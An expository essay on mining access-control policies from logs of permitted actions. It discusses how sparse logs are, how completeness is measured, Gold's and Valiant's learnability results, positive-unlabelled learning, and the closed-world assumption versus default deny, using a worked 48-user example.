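# Learning What Is Permitted from Logs of Permitted Actions

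## What does an access log record, and what does it leave out?

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, such as which nurse may open which patient's record. An organisation writes these rules in a policy, and software checks each attempted action against the policy before allowing it. Many systems also keep a log of what people did. In a large organisation, the policy covers thousands of users and thousands of permissions, administrators maintain it by hand, and mistakes pile up over the years. Researchers have therefore tried to work backwards, using programs that produce a set of rules from the log. This is called policy mining, and it can also start from existing lists of permissions.

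Xu and Stoller (2018) note in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that logs provide only a lower bound on the permissions that people hold. If somebody used a permission, the system must have granted it, but it may or may not have granted the permissions nobody used. To be useful next month, a policy has to allow some actions that nobody has taken yet, so mining a policy from a log requires choosing which of those actions to allow.

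### Requests and rules

A *request* consists of a user, an operation and a resource, such as a particular nurse reading a particular patient's record. It counts as a request whether or not anyone makes it, so a system with 1,000 users, 3 operations and 10,000 resources has 30 million requests. *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (Cotrini Jimenez, 2019) combines the operation and the resource into one "permission", so that a request is a user paired with a permission. This difference does not affect what follows. A policy permits or denies every request, and the requests it permits are its *entitlements*. Under the usual enforcement rule, default deny, the system refuses any request that no rule grants.

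The simplest way to write a policy is a table with a row for each user and a column for each permission. Such tables quickly become hard to manage because each new employee requires a decision in every column. Roles reduce this work by letting an administrator define a nurse's permissions once and then assign that role to every nurse. But roles work only where many people need the same permissions. Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of a university with 10,000 students and 100 courses, where students may see the contents of only their own courses. Two students rarely take exactly the same set, so in the worst case the university needs one role per student.

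An *attribute-based rule* covers the same university in one line: a student may open a course if it is on that student's list. Attributes are recorded properties of users and resources, such as job, department or country. A rule built from them applies even to people its author doesn't know about, including next year's intake. That makes such rules attractive as the output of a miner, but it also makes a bad one more harmful, because one careless condition can open a resource to a whole department.

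### What an entry holds

In Xu and Stoller's model a log entry has four fields: user, resource, operation and time. Strip out the times and the repeats and what remains is a set of distinct requests. Call it *L*, and call the set of requests that some mined policy grants *G*. The two sets can differ in two directions:

- over-assignments against the log = *G* \ *L*, the requests that the policy grants and the log does not contain;
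- under-assignments against the log = *L* \ *G*, the requests that the log contains and the policy does not grant.

The same subtraction works with another set in place of *L*, such as everything the system currently allows, and the result can differ. In a small example from Xu and Stoller, a three-entry log records a lecturer adding a score to a course's gradebook, the lecturer reading a score, and the course's teaching assistant adding a score. The policy behind the log lets anyone who teaches the course do both things. A mined policy that lets the assistant read scores therefore contains an over-assignment relative to the log but none relative to the original policy. Over-assignments are errors only relative to a reference set, so their number means little unless the reader knows which set was used.

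None of the four fields gives the outcome of a request, so a log of this kind doesn't record refusals. Cotrini Jimenez assumes that every entry also includes the system's decision. His datasets did not give the number of times each request occurred, however, so his methods treat a request made a thousand times like one made once. Xu and Stoller keep the relative frequencies. Neither format has a field for the reason for an access, or for whether the organisation would have approved of it.

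### Four ways to be absent

If a month's log shows no access by a hospital pharmacist to the register of controlled drugs, there could be several explanations. She may have permission but not use it because a colleague always handles the register. She may have permission but not need it until the annual stocktaking in December. The policy may bar her, and she may never have tried to open the register. Or she may have tried and been refused, and the log records only successful attempts.

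An administrator who knew which of these was true would withdraw the permission in the first case, leave it in place in the second, and have nothing to do in the third. In the fourth, the refusal might be correct, or it might be a mistake that is stopping her from working. The log is identical in all four cases. One option is to treat everything unlogged as forbidden, which is known as the closed-world assumption, but that choice has to come from outside the log.

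Logging for longer helps with only one of the four cases. Another year will turn many "not needed yet" cases into entries, but it will do little for permissions that nobody needs or prohibitions that nobody tests. Recording refusals helps with the fourth case, but it helps less than one might hope with untested prohibitions. Cotrini Jimenez observes that users generally go only to resources they have access to, and that the rare refusals in a log come mostly from human error rather than malice. Someone set on stealing data would try different things from those recorded in these refusals.

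### Three real logs

Cotrini Jimenez calls a log *sparse* when it contains less than 10% of all possible requests. He examined three real ones, and reports that all three were sparse and that the policy had authorised more than 95% of the requests in them. (The introduction to the thesis gives the second figure as 90%.)

The first dataset comes from Amazon, through a prediction contest on the website Kaggle, and covers more than 12,000 users and 7,000 resources. Fewer than 7% of the users had requested access to any one resource. The second, also from Amazon, covers more than 36,000 users and 27,000 permissions, and fewer than 10% of the users had requested any one permission. The third records access to a computer lab by students at ETH Zurich, the Swiss university, and covers more than 50,000 users. Fewer than 1% of the students had requested access, and the system had refused fewer than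 5% of those.

If anything, the percentages for Amazon understate how sparse these logs are, because they cover only the resources with the most requests. The full data would not fit in memory, so Cotrini Jimenez split it into one problem per resource and kept the most requested ones. OpenML's catalogue entry for the Kaggle data, *Amazon_employee_access* (2015), lists 32,769 requests that were granted or denied. With 12,000 users and 7,000 resources, that is about 0.04% of the 84 million possible pairs.

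The three logs also record different events. According to OpenML, the Kaggle rows are requests to be given access, which supervisors approved or rejected by hand. They approved 30,872 of the 32,769 requests, or 94.2%, a little under the thesis's "more than 95%". An approval shows that someone thought the employee should have the access, but not that the employee ever used it. The second dataset is even less like a log of use. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Amazon Access Samples* (2011) describes it as a sample of access provisioned within the company, with a table of who holds what and a history of additions and removals. Only the computer lab's log records people trying to open a door.

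I would not expect the general pattern, mostly blank and otherwise mostly yes, to depend on this. 

### Sparse and still nearly complete

It is tempting to read "less than 10% of all possible requests" as "more than 90% of the permissions are missing". That is a mistake, because sparsity and completeness have different denominators. *Log completeness* is the share of a policy's entitlements that appear in the log at least once. With *E* for the set of entitlements:

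- share of possible requests in the log = |*L*| / |all possible requests|
- log completeness = |*L* ∩ *E*| / |*E*|

The university described earlier, with 10,000 students and 100 courses, has a million possible requests. If each student takes five courses, the policy has 50,000 entitlements. If every student opens all their courses at least once during the term, the log contains 50,000 distinct requests. The log is sparse, with 5% of the possible requests, but its completeness is 100% because it includes every entitlement.

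Suppose instead that the university lets all students browse all courses, and they happen to open only their own. The log is identical, but its completeness is 5%.

Working out how complete a log is therefore requires knowing the policy, which is what the miner is trying to find. The ETH lab's log contains under 1% of the student body. It may be close to complete if the university admits only a small group of students to the lab, but it is missing nearly all of the entitlements if the university admits everybody.

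There is little evidence about how complete logs are in practice. Xu and Stoller regard completeness of 90% and above as typical, and treat anything lower as a severe stress test for their miner. They base this on one case, earlier work by Molloy, Park and Chari on mining roles from real logs, where the true policy was also unknown. The mined policies granted at most 0.52% more than the logs contained. Molloy and his colleagues counted this as a good result, so Xu and Stoller infer that they must have thought the logs about 99% complete. The 99% figure is therefore inferred from the researchers' opinion of their result rather than measured.

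### Which policy is the miner looking for?

So far this report has used "the policy" to mean three things. The *enforced policy* is what the system allows today. The *intended policy* is what the organisation would allow if it had written down its wishes fully and correctly. The *needed permissions* are those that people will have to use in their work.

Any of the three can be a reasonable target for a miner, depending on the job. A firm that has bought a smaller one and must translate the smaller firm's access rules into another policy language starts from the enforced policy. Xu and Stoller consider a similar case, in which the existing rules are embedded in a program's code or aren't enforced by a computer at all. They score their miner by how closely it reconstructs the original policy. An administrator trying to find out why users keep complaining about refusals wants the intended policy.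 A security team that wants to remove unused permissions looks for what users need. These targets overlap but are not the same, since a student may be welcome in a lab and never have a reason to go there.

A figure in Cotrini Jimenez's thesis shows how much they can differ. It depicts an organisation with 48 users and a single permission, so each user stands for one request. Users have two attributes, country (France or the US) and job (engineer, manager, secretary or technician). The ratios in the thesis imply 16 French users, four in each job, and 32 US users, eight of them engineers. Assuming the US users are divided evenly among the four jobs, eight are secretaries.

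| Group | Users | In the log as authorised | Enforced policy grants | Intended policy grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French engineers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| French managers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| French secretaries | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| French technicians | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| US engineers | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| US secretaries | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| US managers and technicians | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 16 | 20 | 28 |

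The figure also marks some refusals. Leave those out, as a log of permitted uses would, and 16 names remain.

Compared with the intended policy, the enforced policy has four over-assignments (the French technicians) and 12 under-assignments (four US engineers and all the US secretaries). Over-assignments are harder to find because nobody complains about having an extra permission, while wrong refusals tend to get reported. In the figure, the four US engineers in the log were refused at first, reported it, and were given access as exceptions. Whether a US engineer appears in the log therefore depends partly on whether they reported being refused.

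In this small example, the log holds at least a third of the possible requests, so it is not sparse. It contains 16 of the 20 requests that the enforced policy permits (80% completeness) and 16 of the 28 that the intended policy permits (57%).

A candidate policy that admits every engineer, together with the French managers and secretaries, grants the permission to 20 users. Compared with the log, it has four over-assignments, the US engineers who do not appear there, and no under-assignments. Compared with the enforced policy, it has the same four over-assignments and four under-assignments, the French technicians. Compared with the intended policy, it has no over-assignments and eight under-assignments, the US secretaries. Most of the difference between these results comes from the French technicians, whom the organisation wants to keep out, and the US secretaries, whom it wants to let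 in, and neither group appears in the log.

The table omits the needed permissions because the figure gives no information about them. Perhaps no US secretary has ever had a use for such a permission, or several have but assumed that asking was pointless.

### Entries that should not be there

The argument about what logs leave out assumes that every logged action is legitimate. This is true in the 48-user organisation, where all 16 logged users fall inside the intended policy, but real logs also contain misuse. If a French technician had used the permission, the system would have allowed it and written an entry indistinguishable in form from an engineer's.

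Cotrini Jimenez calls any use that the enforced policy allows but the organisation's security policy forbids "privilege abuse", even when the user meant no harm and didn't know it was forbidden. Some users do mean harm, and he cites Barings, a British merchant bank that went bankrupt in 1995 after an employee made fraudulent and unauthorised investments, and a 2018 Verizon report in which 54% of healthcare data breaches involved insiders.

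Xu and Stoller call such entries noise, and trace them to permissions that the current system should not have granted. A miner that must cover every logged request will copy the noise into the new policy, so theirs may leave some requests out. It drops low-quality rules and flags as suspect any logged request that only those rules covered. An analyst then has to work out whether each suspect request reflects a wrong permission or a wrong or missing attribute in the personnel data, or is a false alarm.

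## Can the limits of permission be learned from permitted actions alone?

Even if every action in a log is one the organisation wanted to allow, the log can fail to show where permission ends, however long it is.

### Attempts multiplied by permission

Take a log that records only successful actions. How often a request appears in it depends on how often the user tries and on whether the system lets the attempt through:

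rate of entries = rate of attempts × permission

Permission is 1 if the policy grants the request and 0 if it does not. If the hospital pharmacist described earlier tries to open the drugs register twice a week and the policy lets her, the log gains 2 × 1 = 2 entries a week. It gains none if she tries as often but the policy bars her (2 × 0 = 0), or if the policy lets her but she never tries (0 × 1 = 0). Those last two cases produce identical logs, even after ten years.

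Statisticians say that a quantity is *not identified* when different values of it would produce exactly the same data, so collecting more of that data doesn't help. An entry in the log shows that the action was permitted, since the product can exceed zero only if permission is 1. A blank doesn't show whether the action was permitted unless we know one of the two factors from outside the log. A record of refusals would supply one for the requests that people try, because it shows attempts separately from their outcomes. The pharmacist's duties would also supply one if they make clear how often she would open the register given the chance.

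Much of the theory of learning from positive examples consists of assumptions that replace the missing factor. Some restrict which policies are possible, and others describe how attempts arise.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a similar problem for languages. A learner receives sentences from a language one at a time. It never sees an ungrammatical sentence, and every sentence of the language eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language from a known class it is seeing. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again, although it isn't told when this has happened. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

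The proof idea carries over to access control in an organisation that never stops hiring and numbers its staff 1, 2, 3 and so on. The candidate policies for a certain door are "the first *n* staff may enter", for every *n*, and "everyone may enter". An adversary chooses the order of the log. Employee 1 enters repeatedly until the learner guesses "the first one only". The learner must eventually guess this, because it could be the true policy. Then employees 1 and 2 enter until the learner guesses "the first two", and the adversary continues in this way. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, it fails to learn that finite policy. If it makes them all, every employee eventually enters, so the log is a valid log of "everyone may enter", but the learner never settles on that answer.

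Wikipedia's article *Language identification in the limit* explains that negative examples remove the obstacle. The learner can guess "everyone" until a refusal appears in the log, and after that guess the smallest policy that covers all the people who have entered.

The theorem greatly interested linguists because children also seem to learn a language with little information about which sentences are wrong. Some concluded that children must be born with limits on which languages they consider, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ on exactly what the theorem shows.

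Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which classes a learner can handle. Each candidate *C* needs what she called a *tell-tale*, a finite set *T* of examples from *C* that is not contained in any smaller candidate within *C*. Once the learner has seen *T*, it can safely guess *C*, because no smaller candidate within *C* fits the data. If the truth includes something outside *C*, an example of it will turn up later. In the story of the door, "everyone" has no tell-tale, because any finite group of employees fits inside "the first *n*" for some large enough *n*. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the research that grew out of this condition.

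### What carries over to a finite organisation

A real system has a finite number of possible requests, even if that number is 30 million. Gold's theorem doesn't apply here, because it applies only if at least one candidate policy is infinite. A learner that always guesses exactly the set of requests seen so far will eventually get any finite policy right.

But this relies on Gold's condition that every example eventually appears, and access logs don't meet it. Some students are allowed into a lab but will never go there, so the log will never show their permission. A permission that an accountant needs once every ten years will appear too late to be useful. The finite case therefore avoids Gold's theorem but still has the problem of multiplication by zero.

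Part of Gold's argument still applies. If a guessed policy is too small, someone will eventually use a permission it leaves out, and the new log entry will show that the guess was wrong. But no log of permitted actions can ever contradict a guess that is too large. For example, a policy that grants everything to everyone is consistent with every possible log.

Tell-tales also carry over. In Cotrini Jimenez's 48-user example, the evidence needed to establish that a policy admits all 16 French users depends heavily on the candidates.

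- If each candidate is a single rule that names at most one country and one job, then two French users with different jobs are enough. Any such rule that covers both must cover every French user.
- If a candidate may combine several rules of this kind, the log must contain four users, one from each job.
- If a candidate may list people by name, the log must contain all 16.

The example's log contains the French engineers, managers and secretaries but none of the four technicians. With the first set of candidates, that is more than enough evidence to conclude that the technicians are permitted too. With the other two sets it is not enough, and nothing in the log indicates which set to use.

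People who build policy miners accept the general point. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which presents a general method for building them, concludes that nobody can expect a miner to deduce all permissions from logs with barely 7% of the possible requests. The conclusion is right, but the percentage is a poor reason for it, because a log with few of the possible requests can still contain every permitted one.

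### Restricting the rules

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gave the first precise answers about how narrow the set of candidate rules must be for learning to be possible. These answers cover rules built from yes-or-no attributes. The learner sees random positive examples, drawn at whatever frequencies they naturally occur. It must produce a rule that never accepts a negative example and that, with high probability, rejects only a small share of future positive examples.

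The simplest case is a single conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold. The learner starts with every possible condition and its opposite ("is French", "is not French", "is an engineer" and so on), which nobody can meet. For each permitted case in the log, it removes the conditions that the case fails. The remaining conditions form the strictest conjunction that permits every case in the log. This conjunction never permits anything the true rule forbids, because every permitted case meets all the true rule's conditions, so the learner never removes one of them. At worst, it keeps some conditions that the true rule does not require.

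Valiant also bounds the number of examples this takes. With 10 yes-or-no attributes, the rule starts with 20 conditions. About 4,900 random examples (2 × 100 × (20 + ln 100)) are enough to have 99% confidence that the rule will miss at most 1% of future positive examples. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of attributes, and none need to be negative.

All of this assumes that the true policy is a single conjunction. The guarantee fails in the 48-user example because no single conjunction can express the intended policy. The only condition that all 16 logged users meet is "is not a technician", so the tightest conjunction admits 36 people, including eight US managers whom the intended policy excludes.

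Valiant's first theorem covers a wider class, in which each condition may contain up to *k* alternatives. The intended policy belongs to this class with *k* = 2, because it can be written as "is not a technician" and "is French or is not a manager". Running the same procedure with two alternatives per condition keeps, among others, "is not a technician" and "is French or is an engineer". Together, these two conditions admit every engineer, the French managers and the French secretaries. The intended policy also permits all 20 of these people.

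The result still shuts out all eight US secretaries, whom the organisation wants to let in. Valiant's guarantee allows this because it weights each missed case by how often it appears among the examples. People who never appear in the log have a weight of zero, so a learner can miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. That may be acceptable to an administrator who cares about needed permissions, at least while needs stay the same, but it doesn't help one who wants to recover the intended policy.

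The policies that miners usually produce are harder to learn because they are unions of rules, which permit a request if it satisfies any one of several conjunctions. Suppose the log contains requests from a French manager and a US engineer. One broad rule may have admitted both, or two narrow rules may have admitted one each, and positive examples are consistent with either. The tightest union always has a separate rule for every logged request, so it permits only the requests already in the log.

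Valiant got around this for unions without negative conditions by letting the learner ask questions. The learner takes a positive example, drops one condition at a time, and asks an "oracle" whether everything that meets the remaining conditions is still permitted. If so, the dropped condition was irrelevant. A policy with 10 rules over 20 attributes needs at most 200 such questions. In an organisation, the oracle would be an administrator, whose answers to questions like "Would you admit any engineer, whatever the country?" provide information that the log does not contain.

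Valiant left open whether examples alone could be enough to learn these unions. *Proper Learning of k-term DNF Formulas from Satisfying Assignments* addresses the problem for unions of a fixed number of conjunctions and restricts the probabilities with which the examples arise. Xu and Stoller's miner has neither an oracle nor such a restriction to rely on. They compare its task to inductive logic programming, in which a program derives logical rules from facts, and particularly to versions that learn from positive examples and let the rules imply more than the facts.

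### When the safe answer is not a valid policy

Striking out conditions is one case of a general method, which is to grant only the actions that every candidate policy covering the log permits. Learning theorists call this set of actions the *closure* of the log. If the true policy is among the candidates, it permits every action in the closure.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies when a learner can approximate the true policy if wrong grants count as errors too, each weighted by how common the request is. Its proof illustrates the identification problem. For any request outside the closure, at least one candidate policy permits everything in the log but refuses that request. Suppose that this candidate is the true policy and that half of all attempts are that one request. The log looks no different, because it omits refusals. A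 learner that grants the request based on this log is therefore wrong half the time.

A learner that sees both granted and refused requests can pick any policy that fits a large enough sample, provided the class of policies is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of requests that the class can divide into granted and refused in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for this kind of learning, but Ben-David and colleagues show that it is not enough when all the examples are granted requests.

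One difficulty is that the closure may not be a policy the learner is allowed to output. Suppose, adapting an example from the paper, that a system accepts only three kinds of policy: Ann alone, Ben alone, or Ann and Ben with exactly one other person. If the log contains many entries, all by Ann or Ben, the closure is {Ann, Ben}, which the system doesn't accept. The paper's learner adds a third person at random from a large pool of *N* people. Any particular outsider is then permitted with probability at most 1/*N*, so the expected error is small. This disproves a 1987 conjecture that such classes are unlearnable.

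The full condition generalises the trick. For any tolerance η, however small, and any log, there must be a list of candidates that each cover the log, with each request outside the closure appearing in at most a fraction η of them. The list's length may depend on η but not on the log. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this property and a finite VC dimension are together necessary and sufficient for learning from positive examples within the class.

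This answers a long-standing mathematical question, but an administrator should not copy the method. It gives a real permission to a randomly chosen outsider, and the error counts as small because the outsider is one among many. The method is also limited in a finite organisation, since with *N* people in the pool, somebody's chance of receiving the permission is at least 1/*N*. In practice, the miner should be able to output short lists of names as well as general rules, so that it can return {Ann, Ben} when the log supports nothing more general.

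### Preferring smaller policies

The closure uses the log only to rule out candidate policies. A Bayesian learner also weighs each surviving candidate by how well it predicts the log, which favors smaller policies.

Suppose a log contains five entries and two candidate policies cover all five. One grants 20 requests and the other grants 40. If every entry is an independent random draw from the granted requests, the log has a probability of (1/20)⁵ under the smaller policy and (1/40)⁵ under the larger one. Each entry is half as likely under the larger policy, so the ratio is 2⁵, or 32 to 1 in favour of the smaller. If the two policies were considered equally likely beforehand, the smaller one should now be given a probability of about 97%. If the five draws cannot repeat, as in a log stripped of duplicates, the ratio is about 42 to 1.

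By this measure, the best policy grants only the five logged requests. It beats the policy that grants 20 by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The learner doesn't always choose it because of the prior, the probability that it gives to each policy before seeing the log. In an organisation with 48 users and one permission, there are 1,712,304 different lists of five names. If the learner gives all of these lists together the same prior probability as one simple rule that admits 20 users, each list starts out 1.7 million times less likely than the rule. After the five entries, the rule is still ahead by about 1,670 to 1. The learner's preference for small policies comes from the log, but its opposing preference for simple ones has to come from the prior.

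The random draw is a strong assumption. If one nurse made all five entries on her daily round, they provide little more evidence than one entry, and the ratio drops from 32 to 1 to about 2 to 1. If nobody has a reason to make the 20 extra requests in the larger policy, the log is equally likely under both policies and the ratio is 1 to 1. The reason to prefer the smaller policy depends on expecting that the extra permissions, if they existed, would have shown up in the log.

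There is also a non-Bayesian version with a guarantee. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a theorem that Liu and colleagues published in 2002. The learner receives a random sample of positive cases and a random sample of unlabelled cases from the whole population. Among the candidates that cover all the positives, it picks the one that covers the fewest unlabelled cases. If one of the candidates is correct, the learner's error is small with high probability once both samples are large enough. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error.

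Unlabelled requests don't make up for a shortage of log entries, even though they are easy to get in access control by listing every combination of user, operation and resource. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that a learner needs a minimum number of positives however many unlabelled cases it has, and a minimum number of unlabelled cases however many positives it has. The proofs are for harder settings than the one Liu and colleagues assumed. Both minimums grow with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many of each.

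### Treating the log as a random sample

*Positive-unlabelled learning* is learning from some known positives and many cases of unknown class. It is common in medicine and biology, where a database may list proteins known to have some function and researchers want to find unlisted proteins that also have it. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced a simple and widely used formula.

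In terms of an access log, let *x* be the attributes of a request. Let *y* = 1 if the policy permits it, and let *s* = 1 if it appears in the log. Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled cases are a completely random sample of the positives, so that every permitted request has the same chance *c* of appearing, whatever its attributes. Then

p(*s* = 1 | *x*) = p(*y* = 1 | *x*) × *c*

and therefore

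p(*y* = 1 | *x*) = p(*s* = 1 | *x*) / *c*.

A program can estimate p(*s* = 1 | *x*) by learning to tell logged requests from unlogged ones. Dividing this estimate by *c* gives the probability that a request is permitted. If each possible request counts once, *c* is log completeness.

Completeness, *c*, depends on the unknown policy, but Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging p(*s* = 1 | *x*) over known positives. This gives the right answer if any action with the attributes of a known positive is certain to be permitted, because its chance of being logged is then exactly *c*. In a test with artificial data, they labelled 20% of the positives at random, and the method estimated *c* as 0.1928 from only 20 labelled cases. That is impressively close to the true value of 0.2, but they had constructed the data to satisfy the assumption.

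The method goes wrong on the 48-user example. All the French engineers, managers and secretaries are in the log, along with half of the US engineers. The estimate of *c* is the average over the 16 logged users, (12 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.875. Dividing 1 by this gives a French engineer a 114% probability of being permitted. Elkan and Noto point out that values above 100% are impossible under their assumption, so something is wrong, although in groups this small some of the excess could be chance.

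They also give a formula for a case that is not in the labelled set. If *g* is the share of requests with the same attributes that do appear in the log, the probability that the missing one is permitted is

*g*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *g*)).

The formula gives about 14% for a US engineer who does not appear in the log. It gives zero for the US secretaries and the French technicians, because it multiplies by each group's share of log entries and those groups have none. The method was meant to avoid treating absence from the log as refusal, but it still does so for any group with no entries.

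People use the permissions their work requires rather than a random selection, and people with the same job tend to need the same ones. The enforced policy in the example admits 20 users, of whom 16 appear in the log. The four missing users are the four technicians. If the log were a random sample of 16 of the 20 users, the chance of missing exactly those four would be 1 in 4,845. The example is invented, but the logs of any organisation with a division of labour will have missing users grouped by job.

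This is a familiar complaint about positive-unlabelled data. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) observes that most such data has some selection bias, for instance because the labelled cases were easier to obtain or more obviously positive. In an access log the easy cases are the daily routine, and the hard ones include emergency access and the annual audit. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the usual assumptions "very strong" and propose a weaker one, under which a positive case's chance of receiving a label may depend on its attributes. The constant *c* then becomes a function *e*(*x*):

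p(*s* = 1 | *x*) = p(*y* = 1 | *x*) × *e*(*x*)

That is much more realistic for access logs, but it is again the product of permission and attempts. Separating the two factors requires some information about *e*(*x*) that is not in the log.

### What the silence of four technicians shows

An action's absence from the log is still some evidence that it is not permitted. This evidence is stronger the more likely people would have been to take the action if they had permission.

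Take the four French technicians, and suppose that they either all have the permission or all lack it, with even odds beforehand. Let *u* be the probability that a technician who has the permission would have used it during the period of the log. If the four act independently, the chance that none of them appears despite having it is (1 − *u*)⁴. If they lack it, their absence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they have it is

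(1 − *u*)⁴ / ((1 − *u*)⁴ + 1).

With *u* = 0.5 this is 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%. With *u* = 0.1 it is 0.6561 / 1.6561, or about 40%, not much below the initial 50%.

| Chance that a permitted technician would have used it (*u*) | Probability that they are permitted, if they act independently | Probability that they are permitted, if all four use it or none does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01% | 9% |
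| 0.5 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 50% |

The last column covers the case where a single cause determines whether all four people act, such as whether the French office owns the machine that the permission controls. Their silence is then only as much evidence as one person's silence. Real teams fall somewhere between the two columns.

With *u* = 0.1 and full independence, it would take 28 technicians not using the permission to bring the probability below 5%. Seven months without use by the same four technicians would have the same effect if each had an independent 10% chance of using it each month. That independence is doubtful, since a technician who had no reason to use the permission in January probably has none in February either.

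The result also depends on starting from even odds. Someone who noticed that every other French group has the permission might start at 90% instead. Four independent silences would then lower the probability to 36% if *u* is 0.5, but only to 86% if *u* is 0.1.

In the example, the technicians have the permission because the enforced policy admits everyone in France, but they never requested access. A miner's obvious source for *u* is the other French staff, all 12 of whom used the permission. This suggests a value close to 1, which would lead the miner to conclude wrongly that the technicians almost certainly lack the permission. Estimating *u* this way again assumes that everyone with a permission is equally likely to use it.

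The calculation also applies only to the enforced policy. The US secretaries have no entries in the log either, but the log records only successful actions, and the system would refuse any they attempted. Their absence is therefore not evidence that the intended policy excludes them.

Cotrini Jimenez would still leave the technicians out of the mined policy, more because of the consequences of a mistake than its probability. He considers wrongly granting a permission more dangerous than wrongly refusing one, and people who have never asked for a permission are unlikely to give the administrator much work if they are wrongly refused it.

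## What should be assumed about a request that was never made?

An administrator could follow Cotrini Jimenez in leaving the four French technicians out of the mined policy while still thinking that they probably have the permission. Deciding what to believe about an unlogged request is separate from deciding what to do when one arrives. The two are easy to confuse because the policy omits the technicians whether or not the administrator thinks they have the permission.

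### When absence means no

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) introduced the closed-world assumption for databases that answer questions by logical deduction. It gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects, so anyone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect them.

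Suppose there are four teachers and three students, which makes 12 possible pairs, and a table lists the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. Two of the teachers are listed with student B. If someone asks which teachers do not teach B, the natural answer is the other two. Ordinary logic doesn't give that answer, because nothing in the table rules out further pairs. To get it, the database would also have to list the eight pairs that do not hold, and in most databases such negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. Reiter's solution is to store only the positive facts and, by convention, count an elementary fact as false if the database does not imply it.

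Let *D* be the database, and let *N* contain the statement "not *F*" for every elementary fact *F* that *D* does not imply. A closed-world answer is whatever follows from *D* and *N* together.

Reiter writes that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", so someone unsure whether a certain teacher taught a certain student could not use it. An airline meets this condition because it decides which flights it runs. A written policy under default deny also meets it, because the enforced policy refuses any request that the rules do not grant.

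If the software reliably records every successful action, then a request missing from March's access log is one that nobody successfully made that month. The closed-world assumption is therefore sound for inferring what was done in March but not what was permitted, because people may leave permissions unused however long the log runs.

A false closed-world conclusion sometimes produces a contradiction, which at least serves as a warning. Suppose an auditor knows that either Ann or Ben may approve refunds, but not which of them. Neither "Ann may" nor "Ben may" follows from this, so both count as false under the convention, which contradicts what the auditor knows. Reiter proved that such contradictions cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, which is one where no statement offers more than one positive alternative. A log is a list of positive facts, so it is a Horn database. An analyst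 can therefore assume that every unlogged request is forbidden without ever contradicting the log, no matter how many of those assumptions are false.

### When absence means nothing

Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. In the 48-user example, all 16 logged users are there legitimately, so those 16 are known to be permitted and the other 32 are undecided. Each of the 32 could be permitted or not, so 2³², or about 4.3 billion, policies agree with the log.

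The open-world reading implies nothing false about the 32 users, and an analyst can still treat a long period without requests as weak evidence, as in the calculation for the French technicians. But when a US secretary tries to use the permission, the software must either let her or refuse, so an organisation that adopts this reading has no policy until it decides what the software should do in undecided cases.

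### Refusing without concluding

Default deny is one such decision. Security engineers usually trace it to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that lists it as "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for secure systems.

The case for refusing requests by default is that people tend to report wrong refusals but not extra permissions. This holds however many of the refused requests are really forbidden. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter. The door also stops the manager from coming back in that way, but this doesn't show that the manager is banned from the shop.

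The closed-world assumption is a belief about what is permitted, while default deny is a choice about what to do when no rule applies. An administrator may think it 90% likely that a hospital pharmacist should have access to the drugs register and still refuse her until somebody confirms it. At those odds, refusing is the better choice if wrongly granting access would be more than nine times as harmful as wrongly refusing it.

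Software can refuse a request without recording it as forbidden. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, has one result for "a rule refuses this request" and another for "no rule applies". The component that guards the resource can refuse in both cases, and the organisation can treat the first kind of refusal as settled and send the second to an administrator as an open question.

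In the 48-user example, the intended policy admits 28 users. Measured against it, a policy that grants the permission only to the 16 logged users has no over-assignments and the same 12 under-assignments as the enforced policy. The lack of over-assignments is weak evidence that the policy is good, because it follows directly from the fact that every logged use was legitimate. If the log had included a single misuse by a French technician, the policy would have had one over-assignment.

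This policy may be tolerable for running the system, since the 12 wrongly refused users can ask for access, as four other US engineers already did. But 12 of its 32 conclusions are false, and they can lead to further mistakes. Suppose the system refuses a US secretary by default and stores the refusal as "denied". A second miner, run a year later on a log that now includes refusals, will count her as a confirmed example of someone who must be kept out, even though no one in the organisation decided to refuse her and the first miner just had no rule covering her.

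### Closing only part of the record

Between the two extremes, an analyst can treat some parts of a record as complete and leave the rest open. People who work on *knowledge bases*, large collections of facts such as who was born where, have developed this idea furthest. These collections have many gaps and almost no negative facts, but a program that looks for general rules in them needs counterexamples to distinguish a good rule from one that predicts everything.

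*AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi et al., 2013) proposed generating counterexamples from a *partial completeness assumption*, which says that if a knowledge base contains at least one value of a relation for a subject, it contains all of them. If the knowledge base lists Memphis as Lisa's birthplace, "Lisa was born in Paris" counts as false, but if it lists no birthplace for her, the claim is treated as unknown.

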